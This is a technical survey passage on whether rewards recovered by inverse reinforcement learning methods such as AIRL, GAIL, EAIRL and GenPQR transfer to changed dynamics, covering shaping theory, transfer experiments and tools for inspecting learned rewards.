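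Demonstrations from an environment cannot reveal any change to the reward that shaping could produce there. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) measure the angles between the sets of undetectable changes for two environments. When the angles are small, the sets nearly coincide, so demonstrations from the second environment add little. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from one demonstrator can transfer to small changes in the dynamics, and that two demonstrators in sufficiently different environments are enough for transfer to any dynamics.

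Earlier researchers had examined only whether two environments differed in the right way, assuming perfect knowledge of the demonstrators' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a two-state example to show why such a difference isn't enough when data is limited. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Actions have no effect on where the agent goes in one training environment and almost no effect in the other, so the exact opposite of the true reward explains both demonstrators' behavior almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.8 in return, including the randomness bonus.

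The most direct measurement of entanglement is in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026). They generated random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, and gave each method 100 demonstrations. Some methods saw only one environment, while others could use ten environments that shared a reward. The researchers then computed the best policy for each learned reward in 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the largest loss in true return.

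The table shows these losses averaged over 20 seeds and multiplied by 100. In the "uniform" sets, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of training environments. In the "mixed" sets, they transferred well between some pairs and badly between others.

| What the method learned | Demonstrations from | Uniform set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, by inverse reinforcement learning | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
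| Copied policy, used unchanged | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward, by inverse reinforcement learning | Ten environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, by inverse reinforcement learning | Environments that the algorithm chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |

In the uniform sets, learning from one environment gave a worst-case loss about six times as large as learning from chosen environments did. The copied policy did slightly better than the reward learned from one environment, even though the reward could be optimized again for each new environment. When all ten training environments were equivalent, so that rewards transferred perfectly between them, the methods performed about equally well. This suggests that the differences in the table come from the dynamics.

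In the mixed sets, cycling through all ten environments reduced the loss by only about a fifth, because many of the demonstrations were redundant. The algorithm that chose its own environments picked those that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that were still uncertain. In a separate test with mazes, it often chose mazes where the agent could not reach any goal. The demonstrator moved at random in them, which showed that the ordinary cells all had the same reward.

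These experiments used tables of rewards and assumed that the randomness in the demonstrator's choices was known. They measure the effect of the dynamics without the complications of neural networks, so the size of the loss may differ for simulated robots.

Errors from limited data can also carry over to a new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to reuse a reward. The usual way estimates the reward in the first environment and then optimizes it in the second, which passes on the estimation errors. Solving the equations for both environments together removes the main effect of those errors. The joint method does better both in the paper's theory and in a test in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

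### Separating the dynamics from the learner

In AIRL, the learned reward depends on the learner policy when training hasn't fully converged. Longer or better training can reduce this dependence, which disappears in the states that the policies visit once the learner matches the demonstrator. But a state-action reward depends on the dynamics even after perfect convergence.

A failed transfer test isn't enough to show that a reward has absorbed the training dynamics, because the reward may be unable to train a new policy even in the original environment. An experiment has to train new policies from scratch on the same frozen reward in both the original and the changed environment. It also needs policies trained on the ground-truth reward in both, to check that the changed environment isn't too hard for the optimizer. If only the policies trained on the learned reward in the changed environment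 fail, the likely cause is that the reward absorbed the original dynamics.

A failure to transfer is weak evidence of entanglement if the new policies also fail in the original environment. The AIRL rewards in PointMaze, for example, failed the retraining test in an unchanged maze. Fu and colleagues report that one of their baselines, which classifies whole trajectories, did badly even in the original task, so its failure to transfer is hard to interpret.

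Running the old policy unchanged in the new environment is also useful. If the policy still does well there, the environment has not changed enough for the test to show that a reward is more useful than a copied policy.

Luo and colleagues tested rewards in both settings on four simulated robots. Their method changes GAIL in two ways. It averages copies of the discriminator saved every five iterations, which is meant to make the reward depend less on the last learner. It also penalizes the network for using information that predicts the next state, which is meant to make the reward depend less on the dynamics.

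On HalfCheetah, a reward learned with the averaging but without the penalty could train a new policy in the original environment. When gravity varied between about half and nearly twice its normal strength, new policies learned nothing from the same reward. With a suitable penalty, the reward worked in both settings. The failure without the penalty was probably due to the changed dynamics, since the same reward had worked in the original environment. With neither the penalty nor the averaging, rewards from GAIL did not bring new policies up to the expert's level even in the original environments.

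The penalty does not completely remove the dependence. When both gravity and joint damping changed, policies trained on the penalized reward for the four-legged Ant did much worse than GAIL's original policy did without retraining. The penalty's strength also needed tuning for each robot, and on Hopper the reward learned without the penalty worked better in the original environment.

Villin and colleagues also tested GAIL on their random problems, which gives a rough idea of how much loss dependence on the learner can add. GAIL and the inverse reinforcement learning method in the table's first row both learned from one environment, but the second method computes an optimal policy for each new version of the reward, so it has no half-trained learner. GAIL's loss was 26.62 in the uniform sets, compared with 18.18 for the other method, and 96.06 in the mixed sets, compared with 24.36. The dynamics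 alone can't explain the extra loss. Dependence on the learner is a plausible cause, although the two methods also optimize different objectives.

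## Do state-only and decomposed rewards transfer?

In the three-state example, restricting the reward to the state removed the ambiguity between a bad action and a good state. The full version of AIRL relies on this restriction. Researchers have used its state-only rewards to train new policies in a changed maze and for a damaged robot, but others could not train a good policy on them even in the original maze. The guarantee for these rewards also does not cover tasks where the true reward depends on the action.

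### Separating the reward from the shaping

A function of the state alone cannot do the discriminator's job. For the learner to match the demonstrator, $f$ has to equal the advantage, which differs between actions. Fu and colleagues therefore built $f$ from two functions:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the reward term and $h$ is a potential, as in potential-based shaping. The action affects $f$ only through the next state. In cell 2 of the corridor, $g(s) - h(s)$ is the same for all three actions, and only $\gamma h(s')$ differs. After training, the experimenter can discard $h$ and keep $g$ as the recovered reward.

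Fu and colleagues prove that at the optimum, $g$ is the true reward plus a constant and $h$ is the value function plus a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward $r$ depends only on the state and that the dynamics are deterministic. Setting $f$ equal to the advantage then gives, for every possible move,

$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Let $d(s) = h(s) - V(s)$ be the error in $h$. Rearranging the equation gives

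$$g(s) - r(s) - d(s) = -\gamma\, d(s').$$

The left side does not depend on where the robot moves, so $d$ must be equal in all states the robot can reach from $s$ in one step. From cell 2 the robot can reach cells 1, 2 and 3, so $d$ is equal in those cells. From cell 3 it can reach cells 2, 3 and 4, so cell 4 has the same $d$ too. The error is therefore a constant $c$ in the whole corridor, and $g(s) = r(s) + (1-\gamma)c$. If $c$ is 10, $g$ is 2 in the dock and 1 in every other cell. $g$ ranks policies the same way as the true reward, as long as episodes don't end early.

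Another of their theorems applies to any state-only reward, however an algorithm learned it. If the reward's soft action values in one environment match the true ones, apart from a term that depends only on the state, then under a condition on how states connect, it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics.

### What the proof needs

The argument about $d$ works only if it applies to every state. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Links chain together, so cells 1 and 4 are linked through the cells between them. The decomposability condition requires all states to be linked.

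For example, suppose the corridor is a ring of four cells, and the robot has to move left or right at every step. It then alternates between odd and even cells, so no link joins the two groups. The learned $g$ could add 2 in every odd cell and subtract 1.8 in every even cell. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is 2 for a robot that starts in an odd cell and 0 for one that starts in an even cell, whatever it does, so the demonstrations cannot reveal them. But a new robot that can stay put would sit in an odd cell and collect 2 per step, while the dock in cell 4 would give it −0.8.

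Deterministic dynamics matter because the best discriminator does not depend on the next state when transitions are random. If "right" succeeds 80% of the time, the demonstrator still chooses it with a single probability, so the best $f$ has one value for that choice. The decomposed $f$ differs between success and failure unless $h$ is the same in both resulting cells. For random transitions, Fu and colleagues treat $f$ as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

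The theorem about transfer also covers stochastic dynamics, but its proof has a gap in that case. The equation only constrains the average of the potential over the possible next states, while the proof treats it as a constraint on each of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample with three states in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent in either outer state stays there, and an agent in the middle state moves to each of the three with equal probability. All three states are linked, but the behavior does not determine the reward.

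The proof also uses the demonstrator's mistakes, not just its best actions. Suppose that a learned reward for the four-cell corridor is 1 in the dock, like the true reward, but also 0.5 in cell 1. The optimal policy is still to walk right everywhere. In a 20-cell corridor, however, a robot that starts in cell 1 gets a return of 5 by staying there and only about 1.85 by walking to the dock, so it stays. The theorem excludes this reward because the extra 0.5 changes the soft action values and therefore how often a maximum-entropy demonstrator makes each mistake. So the guarantee depends on the demonstrator making mistakes at the rates the maximum-entropy model predicts.

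Fu and colleagues overstate the converse when they claim that a reward with the right optimal policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Their proof uses a reward that depends on the action, and the conclusion holds for rewards of that kind. But a correct $g$ plus the shaping term $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ depends on the next state and still has the right optimal policy under any dynamics, by the original shaping theorem. An experimenter can therefore transfer either $g$ alone or the whole of $f$. Errors in $h$ may slow a new policy's training, but they cannot change the optimal policy.

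### The shifted maze and the damaged ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in two simulated tasks, with five runs of each method. They learned a reward in a training environment, then used it to train a new policy in a test environment, with trust region policy optimization throughout.

In the first task, a point had to reach a goal behind a wall in a small maze. The opening in the wall was on the left during training and on the right in the test. State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal. Agents trained on state-action rewards followed the old path, which the wall now blocked. GAIL's policy, moved to the new maze without retraining, scored −29.9, and the baseline that classifies whole trajectories scored about −41.

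In the second task, a four-legged ant learned to run forwards, and for the test its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. The healthy ant runs with its body sideways, but the damaged one has to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, so the old movements are useless. A new policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for the policy GAIL had learned on the healthy ant and 315.5 for a policy trained on the ground-truth reward.

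Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) repeated both tests in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also with five trials, and compared AIRL with their own method, EAIRL. The table shows the average score of new policies in the changed environments.

| Reward used to train the new policy | Shifted maze | Damaged ant |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | −4.98 | 432.66 |
| AIRL, state-only | −8.07 | 175.51 |
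| AIRL, state-action | −19.28 | 46.12 |
| EAIRL, state-action | −7.01 | 348.43 |

The two groups report ant scores on different scales, but in both sets of results, policies trained on the state-only reward scored about 41% as high as those trained on the ground-truth reward. In the maze, the state-only reward came much closer to the ground truth. Since the same optimizer did well on the ground-truth reward, the shortfall comes from the learned reward.

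Qureshi and colleagues attribute the ant's shortfall to the state-only reward. The true reward in walking tasks includes a penalty for large joint forces, which a state-only reward cannot represent. Their ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps.

In Fu and colleagues' continuous tasks, $h$ was a neural network and $g$ was linear in the state. A linear reward can't have an accidental peak in a remote part of the maze, the kind of error that ruins retraining. But Qureshi and colleagues used a network with two layers of 32 units for the reward term and still saw the state-only reward transfer, so linearity can't be the whole reason for the success.

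### The cost in imitation

Restricting the reward to the state makes the learner's policy worse in some tasks. When the true reward penalizes actions, the advantage includes a term that depends on the action, but $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$ does not take the action as input. The learner therefore gets a slightly wrong signal even with perfect training. Fu and colleagues gave each algorithm 50 demonstrations, and Qureshi and colleagues gave 20.

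| Task | Source | Expert | AIRL, state-action | AIRL, state-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Fu and colleagues | 1811.2 | 1839.8 | 891.9 |
| HalfCheetah | Qureshi and colleagues | 2139.83 | 1826.26 | 121.10 |
| Ant | Fu and colleagues | 1537.9 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 |
| Ant | Qureshi and colleagues | 935.12 | 645.90 | 271.31 |
| Swimmer | Fu and colleagues | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 |
| Swimmer | Qureshi and colleagues | 76.21 | 49.52 | 33.21 |

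The loss ranges from almost nothing for the swimmer in one study to nearly everything for HalfCheetah in the other. Choosing between the two versions of AIRL by how well their learner policies perform would favor the state-action version, but its reward did worse in both transfer tests.

### Fixing the potential instead of the inputs

EAIRL keeps the action as an input, so the reward can include a penalty on forces. It constrains the shaping term instead. The potential, which can be any function $h$ in AIRL, is an estimate of the state's empowerment, which measures how much the agent's next action determines where it ends up. Empowerment is high in open space and low in a corner, where most moves lead nowhere. Formally, it is the largest mutual information between the action and the next state that any choice of action probabilities can achieve.

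To estimate empowerment, Qureshi and colleagues train a network to guess which action led from one state to the next, and fit the potential to the gap between this guess and the policy's action probabilities. They train the policy on the usual AIRL reward plus a term that shrinks the same gap, which also pushes the policy towards states with high empowerment.

EAIRL had the best learned reward in both transfer tests. It beat state-only AIRL by only 1.06 points in the maze, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.6, but scored about twice as much as state-only AIRL on the ant.

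The theory gives no reason to expect EAIRL's reward to transfer. At the optimum, $f$ still equals the advantage, so a reward term that depends on the action has to absorb the difference between the value function and the potential, which in EAIRL is empowerment. The recovered reward would be free of the training dynamics only if these two functions differed by a constant, and in general they won't, because empowerment is defined without reference to the goal. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the empowerment term helps by keeping the policy from settling too early on a narrow imitation of the demonstrations. If so, EAIRL improves the data that the reward is learned from, but the reward could still fail under a change in dynamics that the two tests did not include.

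### Tests that transfer the policy

Some experiments that look like tests of reward transfer test policy transfer. *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL with options, which are sub-policies that run for several steps until a stopping rule ends them. A higher-level policy chooses between the options, and each option has its own state-only reward. The evaluation moves the trained policy to the new environment without retraining it on the learned reward.

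On an ant with one shortened leg, the policy with four options scored 167.1, AIRL's policy scored 134.3 and the policy with two options scored 122.6. A policy trained on the ground-truth reward scored 335.4. On an ant with legs twice as long, every transferred policy scored between −11.6 and 4.7, while the policy trained on the ground-truth reward scored 142.9. In a grid maze where the gap in a row of lava moved, the method scored 0.81 with four options and AIRL scored 0.64, out of a possible 1.

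These results suggest that splitting a policy into options can make it more robust. They don't show whether a new policy could learn from any of the rewards. In the theory behind *oIRL*, each option's reward is also correct only up to its own constant. A constant shared by all options is harmless, but if one option's constant is higher than another's, the higher-level policy has a reason unrelated to the task to prefer that option.

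### Opposite results in PointMaze

Qureshi and colleagues' −8.07 came from a maze that had changed. Gleave and colleagues got a much worse result from state-only AIRL in a similar maze. New policies trained on their reward did badly even in the maze where it was learned, and also when the wall was moved.

Training length is a plausible explanation. Gleave and colleagues trained AIRL for one million steps with mostly default settings, while Fu and colleagues chose their settings by grid search. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who also transferred AIRL rewards between mazes, count the PointMaze reward as learned only after four million steps, and the ant's only after nine million. No experiment has varied training length alone in Gleave and colleagues' setup, so this explanation remains a guess.

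The theorem cannot resolve the disagreement, because how close a run gets to the optimum depends on training details, including the reinforcement learning algorithm.

### A better imitator that left a worse reward

Zhang and colleagues replaced AIRL's policy optimizer with SAC, which reuses old experience and usually needs fewer samples. They also updated the policy several times after each discriminator update. On four simulated robots, with five seeds, SAC-AIRL learned much faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert's performance. They changed both the optimizer and the number of updates, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

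They then transferred the rewards in five settings. Three moved a reward between mazes with different walls. The other two moved a reward from the healthy ant, once to an ant with disabled legs and once to an ant with legs twice as long. They tested all four combinations of PPO and SAC for learning the reward and then training the new policy.

Rewards from SAC-AIRL transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Rewards from PPO-AIRL worked well in every setting when SAC trained the new policy, which nearly matched a policy SAC trained on the ground-truth reward. When PPO trained the new policy on PPO-AIRL rewards, the policy did well in the simplest maze transfer but fell behind in the other settings.

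An experimenter who used only PPO would have wrongly concluded that the reward did not transfer to the harder environments, although SAC could learn the task from it. Zhang and colleagues recommend learning the reward with PPO and using it with SAC. They also object to earlier papers that used SAC-AIRL, or retraining with PPO, as the baseline.

The paper argues that a better optimizer should improve both the policy and the reward, because "there is no existence of a 'good' policy from a 'bad' reward". Its own transfer results contradict this, since SAC-AIRL had the better policies and the worse rewards.

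Zhang and colleagues also tested rewards saved at different points in training. For the mazes, they used the final reward and five saved at random points between four and five million steps. For the ant, they did the same between nine and ten million steps. New policies trained on each of these rewards did consistently well. This is some evidence that PPO-AIRL converges in these tasks, since the saved rewards should vary in quality if the reward and the learner kept cycling late in training. The results also held when they varied the amount of demonstration data from 10,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

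### Why might SAC spoil the reward?

Zhang and colleagues blame the randomness bonus in SAC's objective. If a demonstrator maximizes plain return but the learner also gets a bonus with weight $\alpha$, a state-only reward that makes the learner copy the demonstrator has to be

$$r'(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s')] - \phi(s) + \gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a'\mid s')\big]$$

for some function $\phi$ of the state. The last term offsets the bonus that the learner expects at the next step. It depends on the policy, and so on the dynamics of the training environment. PPO has no such bonus, and they conclude that its reward lacks the extra term.

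The contrast is less clear-cut than this. AIRL's reward for the policy already includes a randomness bonus, whichever algorithm trains the policy, and SAC-AIRL adds another. Unlike AIRL's theory, this derivation also assumes a demonstrator who does not maximize return plus a bonus. The formula doesn't describe the difference between the two algorithms, though a doubled bonus could still distort the reward.

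In a second paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) give a different explanation for the same pattern. SAC is off-policy, meaning it learns from actions that older versions of the policy chose. They argue that correcting for this requires weighting each sample by a ratio of action probabilities, which makes the updates noisier and the recovered reward less accurate. However, SAC in its usual form does not use these ratios, so the calculated noise applies to other off-policy algorithms.

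An off-policy algorithm without a randomness bonus could help separate the explanations. In the first paper, Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, inside AIRL, but its imitation results varied too much across ten seeds to serve as a comparison. They blame vanishing gradients, since a deterministic policy explores little and at first overlaps very little with the expert's behavior.

McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment suggests another possible explanation for why faster imitation came with worse rewards. In that experiment, a learner that became good quickly left the reward network with few examples of bad behavior. SAC-AIRL also approaches the expert quickly, so its discriminator may train mostly on nearly correct behavior. The experiments with SAC-AIRL don't test this explanation.

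### Can a large environment identify the reward?

The second paper turned to off-policy noise because it had concluded that AIRL's theory was not the obstacle. Its conclusion rests on a replacement for the decomposability condition, which Zhang and colleagues consider too restrictive and hard to check. Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities that the optimal policy moves from each state to each other state, and let $n$ be the number of states. They claim that, as the discount approaches 1, AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant if and only if

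$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = n - 1.$$

Every row of $P$ adds up to 1, so the rank is at most $n-1$. It is lower if, for example, the policy can get permanently stuck in either of two separate parts of the environment.

Since $P$ is unknown in practice, they ask how likely the condition is to hold in a random environment, drawing each row of $P$ uniformly from all probability distributions over next states. One singular value of $P - I$ is exactly 0. For large $n$, all the others are, with high probability, within roughly $n^{-1/4}$ of 1 (about 0.18 for 900 states). The rank is therefore $n-1$, with the other singular values well away from 0. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree. The result makes sense because in such an environment the agent can jump from any state to any other, and one step almost erases the information about where it was.

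Real environments are rarely like this. A robot can only move to nearby states, so almost every entry in every row of $P$ is 0. Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis only to known obstacles that affect few rows of the matrix. In their simulated mazes, the singular values moved away from 1 as the barriers grew wider. For a robot that moves left, right or not at all with equal probability in a corridor of 1,000 cells, the second-smallest singular value is about 0.000003, so the rank is still $n-1$, but only barely.

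A more basic problem is that the condition does not guarantee recovery. In an environment with two states where every action leads to each state with probability one half, $P - I$ has rank 1, as the condition requires. But the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, so it would behave the same under any state-only reward, including the negative of the true one. The proof averages the equations over the policy's actions before solving them, which removes the differences between actions, even though demonstrations only give information about the reward through those differences.

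A correct test would compare actions, because a potential can stay hidden in a state-only reward only if, in every state, its expected value at the next state is the same for every action. Fu and colleagues' random problems have 16 states and 4 actions, which gives 48 equations for the potential's 16 unknown values, and random dynamics almost always rule out all but constant potentials. This explains why state-only AIRL recovered the true reward there even though the dynamics were stochastic. The same reasoning applies in large environments, but if different actions have nearly the same effects, a small error in the estimated policy can hide a large error in the reward.

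### Rewards that depend on actions

These guarantees do not apply when the true reward depends on the action, as it does for a robot that should save energy or a doctor who weighs the side effects of a treatment. A state-only reward cannot match it, and a state-action reward is ambiguous. Another approach is to keep the action in the reward and add outside knowledge about part of it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this with a method called GenPQR. It starts from the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, which is itself a reward that explains the behavior, although a useless one for transfer. Every other reward that explains the behavior has the form

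$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$$

for some function $c$ of the state. One known fact about the reward in each state is enough to determine $c$. In the simplest case, the user knows the reward $k(s)$ of one reference action $a^\dagger$, such as doing nothing. Putting this into the formula gives

$$c(s) = k(s) - \log\pi(a^\dagger\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(s')\mid s,a^\dagger\big].$$

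This is the equation for the value of a policy that always takes the reference action, and standard methods can solve it by regression. GenPQR therefore estimates the policy with a classifier and finds $c$ with a few regressions, without an adversarial loop. It doesn't require deterministic dynamics or linked states.

In the three-state example, recovering the correct reward depends on outside knowledge of the reference actions' rewards. Let action 1 be the reference action in S, with a known reward of 0, and let staying be the reference action in G and X, with known rewards of 1 and 0. Then $c$ is 10 in G, 0 in X and 9 in S, and the reward for action 2 is $-9 + 9 - 0 = 0$, which is correct. If the user instead assumes that the reference action always earns 0, including in G, then $c$ is 0 everywhere and the method returns −9 for action 2, the same entangled reward that AIRL finds with a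 state-action network.

How well the reward transfers depends on how accurate the assumption about the reference action is, and we can't detect a mistake in it from the demonstrations. In this example, the assumption specifies almost the whole reward in advance. It is more useful when doing nothing has a known payoff in every state and the question is how much reward each other action gives. Economists have long used this assumption, for instance in John Rust's model of when to replace an engine.

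DeepPQR, an earlier method by Geng and colleagues, also relies on a reference action. It can estimate the key quantity only from steps where the demonstrator took that action, so it becomes inaccurate when the action is rare, as each action tends to be when there are many. GenPQR can use data from all the actions. In the GenPQR paper's experiments, it recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR and stayed accurate as the number of actions grew.

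GenPQR can also use other kinds of knowledge, such as the average reward in each state. A hospital might estimate that average from separate records of patients and their outcomes, without knowing which treatment each patient received. In a test with 20 actions, GenPQR with a second dataset of this kind recovered the reward more accurately than methods that used only the behavior and a reference action.

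GenPQR needs the demonstrator to take every action with some probability in every state. If an expert almost never makes a certain mistake, there is little data for estimating the logarithm of its probability, and the estimation error passes directly into the reward. GenPQR also assumes that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model. If the demonstrator's mistakes don't fit that model, the method still returns a unique reward, but not necessarily the one the demonstrator was pursuing.

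Comparing policies in the original environment does not require this precision. The paper proves that when the dynamics and the discount stay fixed, every reward that explains the behavior gives the same difference in value between any two policies, so the logarithm of the copied policy is a sufficient reward for this comparison. The choice of $c$ matters when the dynamics or the discount changes, or when someone reads the reward as a description of what the demonstrator values.

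## What do discriminators respond to?

A retraining test can show that a learned reward fails, but not why, so researchers have also examined learned rewards directly by plotting them, changing their inputs, or finding which parts of an image affect the output. These checks take much less computation than training a policy, and many need no ground-truth reward. Researchers have used them to find discriminators that depend on details irrelevant to the task. The checks can also mislead, because a reward that looks wrong can still train a good policy.

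### Reward maps and scatter plots

If the state has two dimensions, we can draw the reward as a map. *f-IRL* includes such maps for a point that starts in the bottom left corner of a six-by-six room and has to cover the room evenly. The maps for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and for the paper's own method, which both learn stationary rewards, look similar, and in both the reward rises with distance from the starting corner. This makes sense, because an agent that always starts in one corner and moves in small steps will spend too much time there unless distant states give more reward.

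The discriminators of GAIL and f-MAX, a related adversarial method, produced different patterns, and these would not train a new agent to cover the room evenly. A discriminator that is flat at convergence gives a new agent no incentive to leave the corner.

Readers can judge a reward map only if they know what pattern to expect. The reward that produces even coverage is not equal everywhere, so a reader who expects a uniform map could reject a correct one. The comparison also covers only one small room. *f-IRL* then used the rewards as shaping potentials for a harder task, with a hard-to-reach goal and distracting rewards along the way. This tests whether the rewards help exploration, but not whether they would produce even coverage on their own, because shaping can't change the optimal policy.

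With more dimensions, researchers can use a scatter plot of learned reward against true reward, with one point per transition. Glazer and colleagues compared their robot-arm rewards this way and found the weak correlation of 0.18 for the single-task speed reward. For rewards learned from several tasks, the correlations were still high on a task not used in training, including 0.81 for action size.

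Shaping can make this kind of plot misleading. In the four-cell corridor, the ground-truth reward and the advantage have the same optimal policy, but their correlation over the 12 combinations of cell and action is only 0.30. On the demonstrated steps alone, the advantage is always 0, so the plot would show no relationship. A correlation of 0.18 is therefore not enough to show that a reward is wrong, and the failed retraining test is stronger evidence against the single-task reward.

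### Removing the shaping before plotting

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, deal with this problem by simplifying a reward before anyone looks at it. Their method searches for the potential $\Phi$ that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity is the average size of the reward over a set of transitions:

$$\min_\Phi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\,|\,\big].$$

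Minimizing this pushes most rewards to zero. Another version minimizes the change in reward from one step to the next, which gives a smooth curve. The method only needs to evaluate $r$, so it works for any kind of reward function. The resulting reward has the same optimal policies as the original under any dynamics.

For example, shaping the corridor reward with the number of cells to the robot's left gives a reward that is nonzero for ten of the 12 combinations of cell and action, with absolute values that add up to 6.4. The potential that reduces this total the most brings it to 2.7, leaving a reward of 0.9 for every move that ends in the dock and 0 for every other move. The original reward was 1 for every step that begins in the dock. These two rewards are equivalent, and it is easy to see that both are about the dock.

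Jenner and Gleave tested the preprocessing method in ten-by-ten grids. They applied several kinds of shaping, including a random potential, to a reward for reaching a goal and a reward for following a diagonal path. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original rewards. In a simulation of a car that has to climb a hill, it recovered the true reward exactly, up to a constant, after two simple shapings, and it simplified the reward after a more complex shaping.

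Learned rewards were much harder to simplify. A reward learned from preferences in the grids still looked noisy after preprocessing, although the goal was often somewhat easier to see. A reward learned by AIRL was even further from the ground truth, and no potential function could remove the difference. Jenner and Gleave conclude that neither learned reward was just a complicated but valid shaping of the true reward.

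The errors remaining in the AIRL result probably come from imperfect training rather than from the reward having absorbed the dynamics. If moves in the grid are deterministic, a fully converged AIRL would learn an advantage that is a shaped version of the ground truth, and preprocessing could have undone the shaping.

One limit of the method is that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to optimize, so a policy trained on the learned reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version. Preprocessing also leaves in place some differences that may not matter in any environment where someone will use the reward. In the car simulation, Jenner and Gleave could plot the reward only along expert trajectories, which would not reveal an accidental high reward where the expert never goes.

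### Saliency maps and hand-made inputs

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied rewards that take images as input. They made saliency maps, which show which pixels affect the reward most, either by taking the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel or by blurring one region at a time and recording how much the reward changed. They used the maps to guess what the network was computing, then tested the guess on images they had made by hand.

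The reward models were trained to predict true reward labels on transitions from an expert policy, which should be easier than learning from demonstrations alone. Because this training isn't adversarial, any surprising behavior can't come from an adversarial loop.

One reward was for a grid where the goal block appears in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent moves onto the goal, covering it, and 0 otherwise. Computing it requires finding the goal in the image before the move and checking whether the agent covers it in the image after the move. The saliency map showed that the network used almost only the image after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 1 when no goal was visible and 0 when one was.

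The hand-made images supported the guess. Removing the goal gave a reward close to 1. Adding a second goal gave a reward close to 0, even though the agent had just reached the first, and adding many goals gave a large negative reward.

In a grid that always has two goals, this reward's outputs were wrong. They were about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative at other times. Reaching a goal still gave more reward than not reaching one, so policies trained on these outputs did almost as well as policies trained on the ground truth. The error would matter if the environment had an object that deletes all the goals, because a policy trained on this reward would head for it.

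Their other experiments used the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. In Breakout, the saliency maps highlighted the ball. In Seaquest, they highlighted the score display, because the displayed score changes at the same moment as the reward. The display in Breakout updates one step too late to be useful. Removing the display made the outputs of the Seaquest reward much noisier but didn't change those of the Breakout reward.

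| Game | Score display | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

The saliency maps clearly did not predict which learned reward would train the better policy. In Seaquest, the policy trained on the learned reward got 58% of the return of the policy trained on the true reward without the display, and 41% with it. The corresponding Breakout figures were 35% and 39%, even though that reward depended on the right object. Michaud and colleagues give one return for each combination, so small gaps may be noise.

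They explain that saliency methods treat all changes in output alike. Multiplying every reward by a large constant changes the outputs a lot but leaves the policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly but change the policy completely. They also warn that their methods may miss problems, which can give a false sense of security.

Another approach is to use a reward that people can read directly, such as a decision tree. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can reduce performance and instead explains an existing reward after training.

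### Irrelevant details in the images

A discriminator can also learn the wrong features because it is trained to tell two sets of recordings apart, and any consistent difference between them helps it do so. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) showed how this happens with simulated robot arms that learn from camera images and 100 human demonstrations. Early in training, the discriminator can use the learner's poor performance to tell the recordings apart. As the learner improves, that difference shrinks and the discriminator relies more on irrelevant ones, so its reward becomes less informative.

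In one experiment, the arm had to lift a red block. The researchers then added two other blocks that played no part in the task. Their improved version of GAIL scored about 165 out of 200 without the extra blocks and about 30 with them. (The improvement was to restart an episode once the learner seemed to be succeeding, so that successful behavior remained mostly a feature of the demonstrations.)

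Żołna and colleagues found that the discriminator had memorized the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. Two tests support this. The learner did much better when its training episodes started from the demonstrated block positions, so that the positions no longer distinguished its episodes from the demonstrations. The discriminator's output approached 1 on the original demonstrations but was below 0.5 on 25 newly recorded ones, so it classified correct human behavior as the learner's.

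A frozen reward of this kind would give a low score to a perfect lift if the other blocks were in new positions. General-purpose regularization can't solve the problem, because the discriminator needs the blocks' positions to evaluate the task.

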